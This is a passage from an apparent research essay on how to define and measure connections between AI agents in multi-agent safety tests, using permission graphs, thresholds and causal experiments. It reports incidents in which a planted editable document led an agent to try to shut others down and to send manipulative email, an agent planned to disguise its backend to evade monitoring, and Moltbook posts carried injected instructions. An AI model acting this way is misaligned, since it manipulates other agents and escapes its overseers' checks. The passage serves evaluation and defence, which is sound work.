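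An evaluator who counted only messages would record no connection between the agents during the sabotage, because they affected each other through locked accounts, terminated programs and a backend that kept changing. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents later left notes for one another in files or code change descriptions. If the evaluator counted those notes as messages, connections would appear just as the conflict was ending. The results would then suggest that agents fight only when they are unconnected, even though the fourth machine had connected all three from the start.

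Suppose three teams in one company had set up these agents without consulting each other. Each team's design document would mention only its own agent and the backend, so none would show a tie between agents. A permission audit would show that three accounts could change the same machine, which means three ties, one between each pair of agents. A command log would show the attacks, but might lead a reader to blame the wrong agent. For example, one Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. The permission audit is the most useful of the three records here, and the company could have run it before any agent started work.

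### Live agents with email and chat

*Agents of Chaos* involved six agents on two Discord servers, with Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn on one and Doug and Mira on the other. The agents also had email accounts. The table shows the number of undirected ties, assuming that any agent could email any other.

| What counts as a tie | Ties | Connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Being on the same Discord server | 7 | Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn; Doug and Mira |
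| Being able to exchange email | 15 | All six |
| Contact in the incidents described here | 3 | Ash, Flux and Jarvis; Doug and Mira; Quinn alone |

The longest of these contacts began when someone with no authority over the agents told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During that time, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux created a scheduled job with no end date to check for messages from Ash.

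The researchers designed this test after a false alarm. Agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner shut Flux down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. A graph showing only the agents would have shown a self-sustaining loop. This risk is common in the study because people initiated most of the agents' actions.

In another trial, Flux mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself. It posted its source code so the two could compare, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. An evaluator who relied on Flux's account would have counted a participant that didn't exist.

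In a more serious case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special instructions. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to make other agents shut down and sent Flux a manipulative email. Ash also shared the link with Jarvis unprompted. From then on, the researcher could change what Jarvis would find there without any further message from Ash. A message log would show only a brief contact between Ash and Jarvis, but the researcher's channel to Jarvis would last as long as Jarvis kept the link. The document is therefore a possible route for an attack on Jarvis, although sharing it does not prove that Jarvis would follow its instructions.

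### The observation window

Stored state can connect agents that never run at the same time, as a coding agent's notes connect it to its successor. Suppose agent A writes instructions in a shared file on Monday and shuts down, and agent B first starts on Thursday and reads them. An evaluator who records only Thursday will see B open a file but miss the directed tie from A to B, which a recording of the whole week would show. The observation window (the period recorded) is therefore part of the definition of a tie, and the evaluator should report it.

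A very short observation window can miss routine contact. OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default to check for work, so a ten-minute recording might show no contact between agents that deal with each other all day. Stopping a run early can also change the result. If Anthropic had ended its runs as soon as one agent locked out the others, it would have recorded some of the Mythos truces as victories by force.

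The start of the window needs as much care as the end, because memories and files can carry over material from earlier agents. In a laboratory, the evaluator can prevent this by starting with empty memories and clean files. In a live system, clearing them would destroy information that people need, so the evaluator can instead save a copy of the stored state and treat any text of unknown origin as possible input from an agent outside the test.

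It is harder to say when the influence of stored state ends, because information can outlast the file that held it. If a system deletes shared files after 30 days, an agent could copy a file's contents into a new file on the last day, and the copy would last another 30 days. Yang and colleagues therefore treat it as part of a system's design whether anyone can later trace and remove information derived from stored state.

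A long window can create false paths if the graph leaves out the dates. Suppose B sends C a file on Monday and receives one from A on Tuesday. A graph of the week shows a path from A through B to C, but B's file was sent too early to carry anything from A's. Recording the time of each contact solves this, and is most important for shared folders and long-lived memories, where contacts can be weeks apart.

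### Are all agents online connected?

One objection to this definition is that it connects almost every agent with internet access. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. If each can read what any other posts, that site alone produces about 3.4 trillion connected pairs. Search engines and popular code libraries would also connect agents that have never visited the site. A graph that connects nearly every agent to every other doesn't help an evaluator decide which agents to test together.

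Some of these remote connections carry attacks. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in Moltbook posts, including 60 duplicate posts from a single source. That count doesn't show how many agents read or followed the instructions. A separate disclosure found that people could edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become harmful after an agent had checked it.

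Two agents need a channel to make contact, but the existence of a channel does not show that either influenced the other. If an evaluator searches thoroughly and finds no channel, that is good evidence that neither agent affected the other. The agents could still fail in similar ways, since they may share a model. If the evaluator does find a channel, they should then check whether anything passed through it and whether that affected either agent.

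The agents Doug and Mira show why the last step matters. In one test, a researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Each agent asked Andy's Discord account to confirm his identity, although the email said the impostor controlled that account. Both refused to cooperate, then congratulated each other on Discord. They had decided separately, so the Discord channel probably did not cause the refusals, but it may have made both agents more confident in a weak check.

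In another test, a researcher asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later discussed the requests on Discord, Doug warned that the researcher was trying the same manipulation on both of them, and Mira wrote that it would stop complying with such requests. Here the contact does seem to have changed Mira's position, although the researchers did not run the same test without the Discord channel. A graph of used channels would show the same tie between Doug and Mira in both tests.

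An available channel does not prove that agents coordinated. This matters less if the evaluator only wants to know where a planted instruction could travel or which permissions to remove. In a closed test with six agents and no internet access, the evaluator can list every known route and check each one. This is impossible on the open internet, so the evaluator has to leave out some channels, perhaps those whose potential influence falls below a set threshold.

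## Connection by possible influence, and where to set the threshold

An evaluator who wants to leave out the weaker channels has to grade them all by strength, because a plain list treats a shared payment system and a public web page alike. Without grades, the graph of a large population tends to form one connected group. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counted a tie whenever one agent on Moltbook replied to another during the site's first three and a half days. More than 97% of the 5,981 agents belonged to one connected group, although the median agent had replied to only one other and 93.5% of comments received no reply.

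An evaluator can grade the tie between two agents by what their permissions allow them to do or by how much contact the logs record. Either method requires a tie threshold, the level a pair must reach to count as connected.

### Parisel's influence graph

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) sets out a detailed method for grading possible influence. The method builds on least privilege, the security rule that an account should have only the permissions its task requires. Parisel is concerned that two agents can each satisfy this rule and still be dangerous together.

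The method starts by mapping the company as a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and units, and single resources such as a file or a queue of requests at the bottom. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest part of the company that contains both. If that part lies *D* levels below the top, the basic distance is ½ to the power 2*D* + 1. This gives 1/2 for resources that have only the company in common, 1/8 for those in the same division, 1/32 for the same department and 1/128 for the same unit.

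Sensitivity then increases the distance. Each resource has a multiplier between 1 and 2, which depends on its own security label and on the labels of the parts of the company above it. Parisel multiplies the basic distance between two resources by the larger of their multipliers. The basic distance changes by a factor of four at each level and the multiplier can at most double it, so two highly sensitive resources in one department are always closer than two ordinary ones in different departments.

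Two agents can meet in two ways. In a resource meeting from *U* to *V*, agent *U* can write to a resource that *V* can read. In an agent-to-agent meeting, company policy lets the two communicate directly. A resource meeting has a direction, but Parisel treats an agent-to-agent meeting as two-way, because even an agent that only hands out tasks reads the results, which may contain planted instructions.

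The influence potential of a resource meeting is the greatest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. For an agent-to-agent meeting, it is the greatest distance between any resource *U* can act on and any resource *V* can act on. If the agents meet in both ways, it is the larger of the two distances, and if they do not meet, it is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *U*, *V* | Two different agents |
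| *W*(*U*), *R*(*V*) | Everything *U* can write, and everything *V* can read |
| *d*(*a*, *b*) | Distance between the resources of actions *a* and *b*, including the multiplier |
| Φ(*U* → *V*) | Influence potential from *U* to *V* |
| θ (theta) | Threshold, chosen by whoever owns the company's security policy |
| *G*(θ) | Influence graph, with a tie from *U* to *V* if they meet and Φ(*U* → *V*) is at least θ |

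The resource two agents share adds nothing to their potential, because its distance from itself is zero. Only their other permissions can raise the potential. An agent that can write to payment records and an agent that can read software signing keys will therefore have a high potential even if they share only a minor queue. Parisel reasons that such a pair joins two distant parts of the company.

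If B's only permission is to write to one file and C's only permission is to read it, their potential is zero. Any θ above zero then removes the tie, although B and C could still assemble a harmful program through the file. Parisel deliberately leaves risks at the shared resource to ordinary access controls. The graph therefore helps find pairs of agents whose combined permissions stretch across a company, but it is a poor guide to whether a planted instruction could pass from B to C.

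### Five meetings and four results

Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company that has ten agents and five meetings between them, all through shared queues. No two agents may communicate directly, so the example does not test the agent-to-agent rule.

| Most distant resource the first agent can write | Most distant resource the second can read | Smallest part containing both | Potential |
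|---|---|---|---|
| Release decision queue | Requested release | One unit in Finance | 1.75 × 1/128 ≈ 0.0137 |
| Rate feed | Signing key | Operations division | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 |
| Wire transfers | Release manifest | Operations division | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 |
| Market-risk report | Deployment policy | Operations division | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 |
| Corporate audit package | Build attestation | Whole company | 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875 |

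In the third row, one agent can write to wire transfers in Finance and to a signing queue. The other can read the signing queue and a release manifest in Engineering, which lists what goes into a software release. The queue connects the two agents, and the potential comes from the distance between the wire transfers and the manifest. Parisel does not claim that data about wire transfers ever reaches the manifest.

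Parisel sets θ at 0.21875. The table below shows the results at this value and two others, along with the number of pairs the method flags for possible collusion. The method flags a pair only if a chain of ties connects the two agents and a further condition holds, such as one agent having the power to approve the other's access.

| Rule for keeping a tie | Ties | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Potential at least 0.01 | 5 | 2 |
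| Potential at least 0.21875 | 4 | 2 |
| Potential more than 0.21875 | 1 | 0 |
| Potential at least 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Changing "at least" to "more than" removes three of the four ties and both flagged pairs, because those three ties lie exactly on the threshold. Rounding θ up to 0.22 in a settings file would do the same. The ties lie on the threshold by design, since Parisel chose θ to match the distance between highly sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering. The method also produces only a limited number of distances, so ties will often lie exactly on a threshold matched to one of those distances.

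Setting θ between the possible distances would be safer. Two resources in the same department are at most 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625 apart, and two in different departments of one division are at least 0.125 apart. A θ of 0.1 therefore separates the two cases whatever the multipliers are. In this example, it keeps the same four ties whether the rule is "at least" or "more than".

Changing the threshold can also change the number of ties without changing the groups. Lowering it from 0.21875 to 0.01 adds one tie, but between two agents already tied in the other direction, so both thresholds give four pairs and two agents on their own. At 0.5, only one pair remains and eight agents are on their own.

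### Why a clean result needs its threshold

Parisel proves that lowering θ never removes a finding of possible collusion. Suppose the method flags two agents at θ = 0.2 and the evaluator lowers θ to 0.1. Every potential that was at least 0.2 is also at least 0.1, so all the ties remain, including those that form the chain between the two agents. Some of the further conditions depend only on company policy, such as who may approve what, so θ does not affect them. Another depends on which actions each agent can reach through its ties, and adding ties can only enlarge that set, so the method still flags the pair.

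Raising θ offers no such guarantee, as the example shows. A result that is clean at 0.2 is also clean at every higher θ, but it may not be clean at a lower one. Readers can therefore learn very little from a clean result if the company doesn't report its θ. The greatest distance the method allows is 2 × 1/2 = 1, so a θ of 1.1 produces a graph with no ties, and any company would pass the collusion check however it assigned permissions.

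The proof also suggests a better way to report findings. For each flagged pair, the evaluator can give the highest θ at which the pair appears, which is 0.21875 for both pairs in the example. A reader who prefers a different θ can then see whether the finding would still hold.

With the joint danger rate in *PsySafe*, however, extra ties can remove a finding by bringing a harmless agent into the group. An evaluator should check how a score responds to extra ties before assuming that a loose threshold is the cautious choice.

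### A policy choice about permissions

The method leaves the choice of θ to the policy owner. Parisel suggests several ways to choose it, such as taking the smallest distance that crosses a boundary between two departments, or a value that most distances in the company fall below. The policy owner should choose θ without considering the permissions that agents currently have, and should record the value and the reason for it. This is sensible because a company that already knows its potentials could otherwise set θ just above any it finds inconvenient.

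The potential measures permissions, not observed influence. Parisel calls it a configuration-risk metric and says it is not evidence that data flowed or that one agent controlled another. The method does not represent time, so it cannot distinguish a permission that applies only after a human approves a request from one that is always in force. Reading a resource and deleting it both count as distance zero. The method's labels also do not cover physical safety or service availability.

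The evidence for the method is thin so far. The method comes from a single-author preprint, and the ten agents are invented to show how the definitions work. Parisel leaves the choice of θ and the accuracy of the findings to future research. The arithmetic and the proof are correct, but they do not show that pairs with a high potential cause more harm in practice.

### Thresholds on observed contact

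Researchers who study email have long used a threshold on contact to decide which people count as connected. *Inferring Relevant Social Networks from Interpersonal Communication* (De Choudhury, Mason and colleagues, 2010) examined emails among 19,817 people at an American university and 4,736 people in or around the energy company Enron. Each pair's score was the geometric mean of the number of emails sent in each direction per year. With a threshold of half an email a year, about 80% of people were in the largest group. Raising the threshold from one to five cut the number of ties to roughly a tenth.

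De Choudhury and colleagues then tested which network best predicted facts such as people's status at the university or who would later email whom. Thresholds of 5 to 10 reciprocated emails a year worked best and improved accuracy by about 30% over naive choices. They conclude that no single network is the true one, and that researchers should choose a definition relevant to their question.

Their scoring rule is better suited to identifying friendships than attacks. A pair with 25 emails one way and one back scores 5, but a pair with 1,000 emails one way and none back scores zero. Under this rule, a compromised agent that sent the same planted instruction to hundreds of others and never received a reply would have no ties. To detect attacks, an evaluator should count messages in each direction separately.

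Other email thresholds also aim to identify lasting relationships. *Long-term evolution of email networks* (2015) keeps pairs who exchanged at least 12 emails in a year. *Temporal patterns of reciprocity in communication networks* (2022) requires five messages, the lowest number at which most of its measures stopped changing much. Among AI agents, a single message may be enough to do harm. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash gave a researcher a lasting channel to Jarvis by sharing one link. A five-message threshold would be reasonable in a study of how agents gradually adopt each other's opinions, but not in a test for planted instructions.

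Stated thresholds are rarer for AI agents, but *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) gives one for Moltbook. It records a coordination episode when at least five agents comment on or upvote the same post or comment within ten minutes. It then links all the agents in the episode, so an episode with nine agents produces 36 ties. Even with this threshold, 97% of agents in the resulting graph were in one group, and the average agent had about 50 ties.

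Mukherjee and colleagues also tried five other settings. The table shows how many episodes they found on posts and how much more attention those posts received than similar ones. Exposure is their estimate of visibility, based on periodic snapshots of the site's feeds.

| Minimum agents | Window | Episodes | Extra early engagement | Extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 minutes | 7,485 | 487% | 185% |
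| 3 | 10 minutes | 5,010 | 436% | 166% |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 3,040 | 413% | 126% |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 5,479 | 506% | 243% |
| 7 | 5 minutes | 3,211 | 402% | 112% |
| 7 | 10 minutes | 2,058 | 352% | 102% |

The coordinated posts received more attention under every threshold setting. The number of episodes varies with the threshold, but it doesn't fall steadily as the rule becomes stricter. With a ten-minute window, requiring five agents instead of three increases the count, perhaps because a looser rule can merge overlapping bursts on one post into a single episode. The estimated effect on exposure varies by more than a factor of two across settings and is largest at the default, which supplies the headline figures.

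These ties are also weaker evidence of contact than they seem. Two agents that upvote the same post within ten minutes may not have seen each other's activity. *Setting the clock* (2026), a study of time windows in research on coordinated accounts, notes that networks built from such ties can connect users who have never interacted. In that research, the length of the window determines whether similar actions count as coordination or coincidence.

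Another way to grade contact is by the share of an agent's input that comes from each of the others. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind to decide what agents see in a simulation. Software gives each of an agent's peers a weight and adds their messages to the agent's prompt, starting with the largest weight, until the included peers account for 90% of the total, then withholds the rest. Because the cutoff is fixed, the number of peers an agent sees depends on how the weights are spread. If one peer has 92% of the weight, the agent sees only that peer, but if ten peers have 10% each, it sees nine of them. Agents with one dominant peer tended to follow it when it was confidently wrong, while agents with evenly weighted peers combined what each of them knew.

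An evaluator reading logs can measure a message's share of an agent's context, but that share reflects only volume. A 50-word message is half a percent of a 10,000-word context, but it could contain the one instruction that matters. *CASPIAN* (2026), a method for detecting attacks that spread among agents, instead scores how closely one agent's output relates to what another does next, after accounting for the second agent's own history. It keeps a separate score for each direction and each channel. This comes closer to measuring influence than a word count does, but someone still has to decide how high a score must be to count as a connection.

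It also helps to set a separate threshold for each channel. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) found that a cutoff suited to accounts with similar hashtags could be too strict for accounts that shared the same posts. For AI agents, ten messages and ten file reads are likewise not comparable. But careful choices seem uncommon even in research on human accounts, where researchers typically select thresholds arbitrarily, according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024).

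A false-alarm budget makes the choice of threshold less arbitrary. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests monitors that score groups of agents for signs of collusion, and sets the alarm threshold so that no more than a chosen fraction of non-colluding groups trigger it. With 200 such groups and a budget of 5%, at most ten may raise an alarm. An evaluator could set a tie threshold similarly by scoring agents with no channel between them and seeing how high the scores go by chance. The budget is still a policy choice, but a 5% false-alarm rate is easier to discuss than a score of 0.21875. The threshold also depends on the comparison groups, which in this study include agents that coordinate honestly in private and agents that refuse a request to collude. Both are harder to tell from colluders than ordinary groups.

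### When a few more ties connect most of the agents

Small changes in a threshold matter most near the point where separate groups merge. Mathematicians study this point with random graphs, in which every pair of agents has the same chance of a tie, independently of the other pairs. Let *c* be the average number of ties per agent. In a large random graph, every group is a tiny fraction of the population when *c* is below 1. Once *c* rises above 1, one group almost certainly contains a substantial share of the agents, and the others stay small.

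An agent is outside the large group only if none of its ties leads there. If the group's share of all agents is *S*, an agent has *cS* ties to it on average, and the chance of having none is *e*^(−*cS*), where *e* is about 2.718. The share of agents outside the group must equal this chance, so solving 1 − *S* = *e*^(−*cS*) gives the values below.

| Average ties per agent | Share of agents in the largest group |
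|---|---|
| 0.5 | Close to 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

For example, 1,000 agents make 499,500 pairs. With 250 ties, the average is 0.5 ties per agent, and the largest group usually has fewer than 15 members. With 750 ties, the average is 1.5, and the largest group has about 580 members. The additional 500 ties are about 0.1% of all pairs, so a slightly lower threshold could add them. One evaluator might then report scattered small groups, while another studying the same agents reports a single group with most of the population.

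However, real agent networks are not random graphs. On Moltbook, about 0.35% of pairs of agents had a tie. In a random graph, two agents with a contact in common would have that same 0.35% chance of a tie. Holtz found that among the average agent's contacts, 47% of pairs had a tie. Pooling the contacts of all agents gives the busiest accounts more weight and lowers the figure to about 4%, still over ten times the rate in a random graph.

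These differences can move the merging point in either direction. If one of 1,000 agents has ties to 400 others and there are no other ties, the average is only 0.8 ties per agent, but 401 agents are in one group. An average below one therefore doesn't guarantee that the groups are small. If the 1,000 agents instead form 100 separate teams of ten, with a tie between every two teammates, the average is 9, but no group has more than ten members.

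*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also supports this point. It compares Moltbook's network with versions in which the ties were rewired at random but each agent kept the same number of ties. The share of agents in the largest group hardly changed. That share therefore seems to depend largely on how the ties are distributed among agents, and the average number of ties alone is not enough to predict it.

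Groups may also separate gradually. When De Choudhury and colleagues raised their email threshold, the largest group at first lost mostly single individuals, and bigger pieces broke away only when the threshold reached around ten emails a year. The random-graph result is a good reason to look for a sudden change, but an evaluator has to check the actual graph to see whether there is one. Even then, some of the graph's structure may come from the cutoff, because applying a threshold to bell-curve data is enough to create a complex network, according to *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks* (2019).

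### Reporting a range of thresholds

The best remedy is to report results at several thresholds. Researchers often do this when they build networks from measurements of activity in different brain regions, and *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013) warns that a poor choice of threshold can lead to wrong conclusions. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) compares coordinated networks at cutoffs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. At each cutoff, the accounts formed a single connected group and more than 95% of them were contrarians. The main finding therefore holds across this fourfold range, although a range that narrow is not a severe test.

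When potentials are based on permissions, an evaluator can cover every threshold instead of a sample, because the graph changes only when θ passes one of the potentials. Parisel's example therefore has four possible graphs, with five ties for θ up to about 0.0137, four up to 0.21875, one up to 0.875 and none above that. A table with four rows would show the result for any θ.

Some researchers would rather find a single good threshold. *Higher-Order Network Structure Inference* (Schroeder, Funk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that favours thresholds where small changes leave the network's structure stable. This guards against results that depend on tiny differences in the threshold, but a stable graph is not necessarily the relevant one. In Parisel's example, the graph with one tie persists across a wider interval of θ than any other graph with ties, from just above 0.21875 to 0.875,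 but it contains neither of the flagged pairs. If the evaluator measures intervals by ratio instead of difference, the graph with four ties is more stable than the graph with one.

*Valued Ties Tell Fewer Lies* (2011) argues for keeping the grades instead of applying a threshold. In its tests on a set of messages, no cutoff was clearly best across different measures. Keeping the grades works well for ranking pairs by risk or finding the agents with the most influence, but not for deciding which agents to run together, since each agent is either in the test or not.

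The work needed to report results for a range of thresholds depends on what the threshold is for. If it only filters an existing graph, extra thresholds add almost no work. For 1,000 agents with 100 permitted actions each, Parisel's method needs about 10 billion comparisons, but the evaluator makes them once and can then apply any θ. If the threshold determines which agents are tested together, each new group needs its own runs, which can multiply the computing and staff time. Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by repeating the test only when a group's membership changes. In Parisel's example, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.21875 produce the same groups, so one set of runs would cover both.

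Reporting results at several thresholds also lets an evaluator emphasise whichever result looks best. To prevent this, the evaluator can name a main threshold and the reason for it before the test, then publish the results at the other thresholds alongside the main one. A test that decides whether a company may deploy its agents needs a main threshold anyway. In Parisel's example, a company that had committed to θ = 0.1 would have to explain the two flagged pairs, even though the result at 0.5 was clean.

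## Connection by causal effect

Under a causal definition, two agents interact with respect to a given outcome if removing the relation between them would change that outcome. The relation-removal test compares the same system with and without that relation. Grading permissions or counting messages can show that one agent could have influenced another, but not that the contact made any difference.

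Language models can respond differently to the same input, so comparing one run of each version provides very little evidence of a causal effect. The evaluator therefore runs each version many times and compares how often the outcome occurs.

Effect of the tie = P(outcome with the tie) − P(outcome without it)

If a failure occurs in 30% of runs with the tie and 10% without it, the tie adds 20 percentage points.

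Whether two agents interact depends on which outcome the evaluator measures. Doug and Mira, the agents that each refused an email from a supposed owner and then congratulated each other, may have interacted with respect to their confidence but not their refusals. It also depends on what happens in the runs. If nothing passes through the package server that C and D share, removing the server leaves D's behaviour unchanged, so they do not interact. To find out whether C could harm D, the evaluator would have to make C upload a faulty library.

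### Four roles of interaction

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure, and each needs a different comparison.

| Role | What happens without the relation | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays much the same | The same attack on one agent, or on the team with its ties cut |
| Amplified | The failure is still possible but less likely or less serious | The same, with measures of how far the failure spreads and how long it lasts |
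| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | Each agent or step alone, then the combination |
| Structurally multi-agent | The question stops making sense | The same relation in a different form |

Amplification covers more than the success rate. An attack might succeed equally often against one agent and against a team, but only the attack on the team reaches an agent authorized to make payments.

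*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal example of a composition-induced failure, in which two agents are each safe on every input but unsafe as a system, so testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem. The paper also points out that a system of agents is itself a bigger agent, so the evaluator could find the failure by testing the pair as one unit. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that they are common among real agents.

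Collusion requires a connection between agents, so cutting every tie between two suspected colluders would eliminate it by definition. The evaluator should instead keep the relation and vary something about it, such as the rules for exchanging messages. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) handles this limit sensibly. Its single-agent baseline uses the same task format, access checker and completion scoring as its multi-agent tests, but marks the information-sharing scores "not applicable". A perfect score would have wrongly suggested that the agent was discreet, when it had no other agent to share information with.

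### One attack, three arrangements

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a document telling agents to email customer records to a stranger. The evaluator runs each of three arrangements 100 times. In the team arrangements, all three agents read the document. The numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 20 |
| Three agents, ties cut | 49 |
| Three agents, connected | 70 |

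The connected team's leak rate is 50 percentage points higher than the lone agent's, but the ties between its agents cause less than half of that increase. Three independent agents that each have a 20% chance of leaking will produce at least one leak in 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of runs. Giving the attacker three chances instead of one therefore adds 29 points, and the ties add the other 21.

Yang and colleagues say a matched single-agent comparison can distinguish an inherited effect from an amplified one. This works if the attacker can reach only one member of the team. If the attacker can reach all of them, the evaluator also needs to test the team with the connections between its members removed. Otherwise, an inherited weakness will look amplified because more agents have it.

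The effect would look inherited if the connected team had also leaked in 49 runs, and it would be composition-induced if only the connected team had ever leaked. The ties could also have reduced the number of leaks, for example if one agent had warned the others, as Doug warned Mira. A protective tie like this still counts as interaction under the causal definition, and Yang and colleagues accept that interaction sometimes makes a system safer.

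More runs also give a more precise estimate of the effect. With 100 runs per arrangement, the 95% confidence interval for the 21-point effect is about 8 to 34 points. With 20 runs and similar rates, it would be about −9 to 51 points, which includes zero. An evaluator who ran the smaller test and found no clear difference could not conclude that the failure was inherited.

### What evaluations compare

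Most of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited lack the comparison that their subject calls for.

| Effect studied | Works | With the relevant comparison | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited or amplified | 21 | 6 compare with a single agent | 15 |
| No meaningful single-agent counterpart | 36 | 12 vary the relation under study | 24 |

The two groups add up to 57 although the audit covers 44 works, so at least 13 works are in both.

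The 15 works without a single-agent comparison test an attack only in a multi-agent system, or compare several such systems. They show that the attack succeeds under the tested conditions, but not whether a lone agent would also have failed or whether interaction made the failure worse. Some may still show that the pattern of ties matters, if a team arranged in a chain fails more often than the same team arranged in a star and nothing else differs. But Yang and colleagues warn that changing the layout often also changes what the agents share and who has authority.

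Among the 12 works that vary the relation, MESA removes or masks communication links, while CalBench keeps the private information the same and compares models and coordination protocols. The remaining 24 works use some other control or have no clear comparison of this kind. They can report that a group failed, and perhaps that a defence helped, but not which relation was responsible.

Of the 44 works, 39 compare at least two conditions, but many of these vary the attack or the defence, which answers a different question.

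Detailed logs alone don't show that one agent affected another. Twenty works record full execution traces, but only one reports an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Even such a graph would not prove causation, so Yang and colleagues recommend checking the graph by replaying the run or removing a component.

*HARP* (2026), which tests a seven-agent financial system, calculates "amplification" from a single trace by dividing the harm from all the agents by the harm from the attacked agents or corrupted channels. If an attacked agent contributes two units of harm and the others contribute four, the ratio is 6/2 = 3. The ratio would also be 3 if the others would have made the same mistakes without hearing from the attacked agent. It is a good measure of how widely harm was distributed, but it does not show that the ties between agents caused the harm to spread.

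### Interference between agents

Statisticians have a well-developed theory of interference, which occurs when the units in an experiment affect each other. Most experiments assume there is none, as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). For example, they assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's health. Vaccine trials are a standard exception, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes, because vaccinating one person can protect others. In a multi-agent safety test, interference is usually what the evaluator wants to measure.

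The theory offers an alternative to disconnecting agents. An evaluator can change what one agent receives and see whether another behaves differently. This is useful in a live system, where disconnecting agents might be impractical.

Causal effects are hard to estimate here because there are so many possible treatment patterns. If each agent either receives a planted instruction or does not, four agents have 16 patterns and 20 agents have more than a million. A single experiment shows the outcomes under only one pattern, which is why *Challenges in Statistics* describes inference under interference as typically impossible without further assumptions.

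*Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) reduces the number of cases with an exposure mapping, a rule that groups the patterns expected to affect an agent in the same way.

*Dᵢ* = *f*(*Z*, *θᵢ*)

Here *Z* records which agents received the treatment, *θᵢ* describes agent *i*'s ties, and *Dᵢ* is the resulting exposure. The mapping is correct if any two patterns that give an agent the same exposure also give it the same outcome. One of their mappings has four exposures:

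- *d*₁₁: the agent and at least one of its contacts receive the treatment
- *d*₁₀: only the agent does
- *d*₀₁: only one or more of its contacts do
- *d*₀₀: neither the agent nor any contact does

For example, suppose agents P, Q, R and S form a line, with two-way ties P–Q, Q–R and R–S. The evaluator tosses a coin for each agent to decide whether to plant an instruction in its input, and only P's coin comes up heads.

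| Agent | Instruction planted | Contact with a planted instruction | Exposure | Chance of this exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | None | *d*₁₀ | 1/4 |
| Q | No | P | *d*₀₁ | 3/8 |
| R | No | None | *d*₀₀ | 1/8 |
| S | No | None | *d*₀₀ | 1/4 |

Q's chance is 3/8 because its own coin must come up tails (1/2) and at least one of P's and R's coins must come up heads (3/4). The effect of having an affected contact is the average outcome under *d*₀₁ minus the average under *d*₀₀. If this effect isn't zero, and the mapping is correct, the agents interact.

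Aronow and Samii weight each observation by one over its chance of occurring, so R's result counts eight times and S's counts four times. Without the weights, agents with many ties would be overrepresented among those with an affected contact. If those agents also fail more often for other reasons, the difference would look like influence. In a simulation on friendship networks from 144 American school classes, having a treated friend raised the number of after-school activities by about 0.5. A plain comparison of averages overstated this effect by 0.42, while the weighted estimates had no noticeable bias.

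They also applied the method to a real anti-conflict programme that researchers introduced in 28 of 56 schools. Eligible students who did not take part but had a friend who did were about 15 percentage points more likely to report wearing the programme's wristband than students in schools without the programme. For participants, the increase was about 30 points. The researchers could detect influence between friends without separating any of them.

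### When the exposure mapping is wrong

An exposure mapping depends on the evaluator's list of ties, so a missing tie can make it wrong. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (Sävje, 2021) distinguishes between using a mapping to define the effect of interest and using it to describe every route by which influence travels. A mapping usually serves both purposes, but it can still define the effect when it misses some routes. For example, a vaccine study can measure protection within households without assuming that nobody protects their neighbours.

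Sävje defines the effect in a way that does not require a correct mapping. Let *ȳᵢ*(*d*) be agent *i*'s average outcome over all the patterns that give it exposure *d*, weighted by how likely each pattern is in the experiment. The expected exposure effect of *a* compared with *b*, for *n* agents, is

*τ*(*a*, *b*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*ȳᵢ*(*a*) − *ȳᵢ*(*b*)]

When the mapping is correct, this equals the ordinary effect. When it is wrong, the result is still a true average, but it depends on how the evaluator assigned the treatment. Suppose that an instruction can travel two steps along the line, so S fails whenever R or Q receives one, but the mapping covers only one step. It then classes S as unexposed whenever neither S nor R receives an instruction, even though Q has received one in half of those cases. S therefore fails in every "exposed" case and in half of the "unexposed" ones, and the estimated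 effect on S is 50 points. In a system with no other planted instructions, planting one in R raises S's failure rate by 100 points.

If the evaluator had planted instructions with a 10% chance instead of 50%, the estimate would have been 90 points, even though the agents and ties would be identical. A report should therefore include how often the evaluator planted an instruction as well as the size of the effect.

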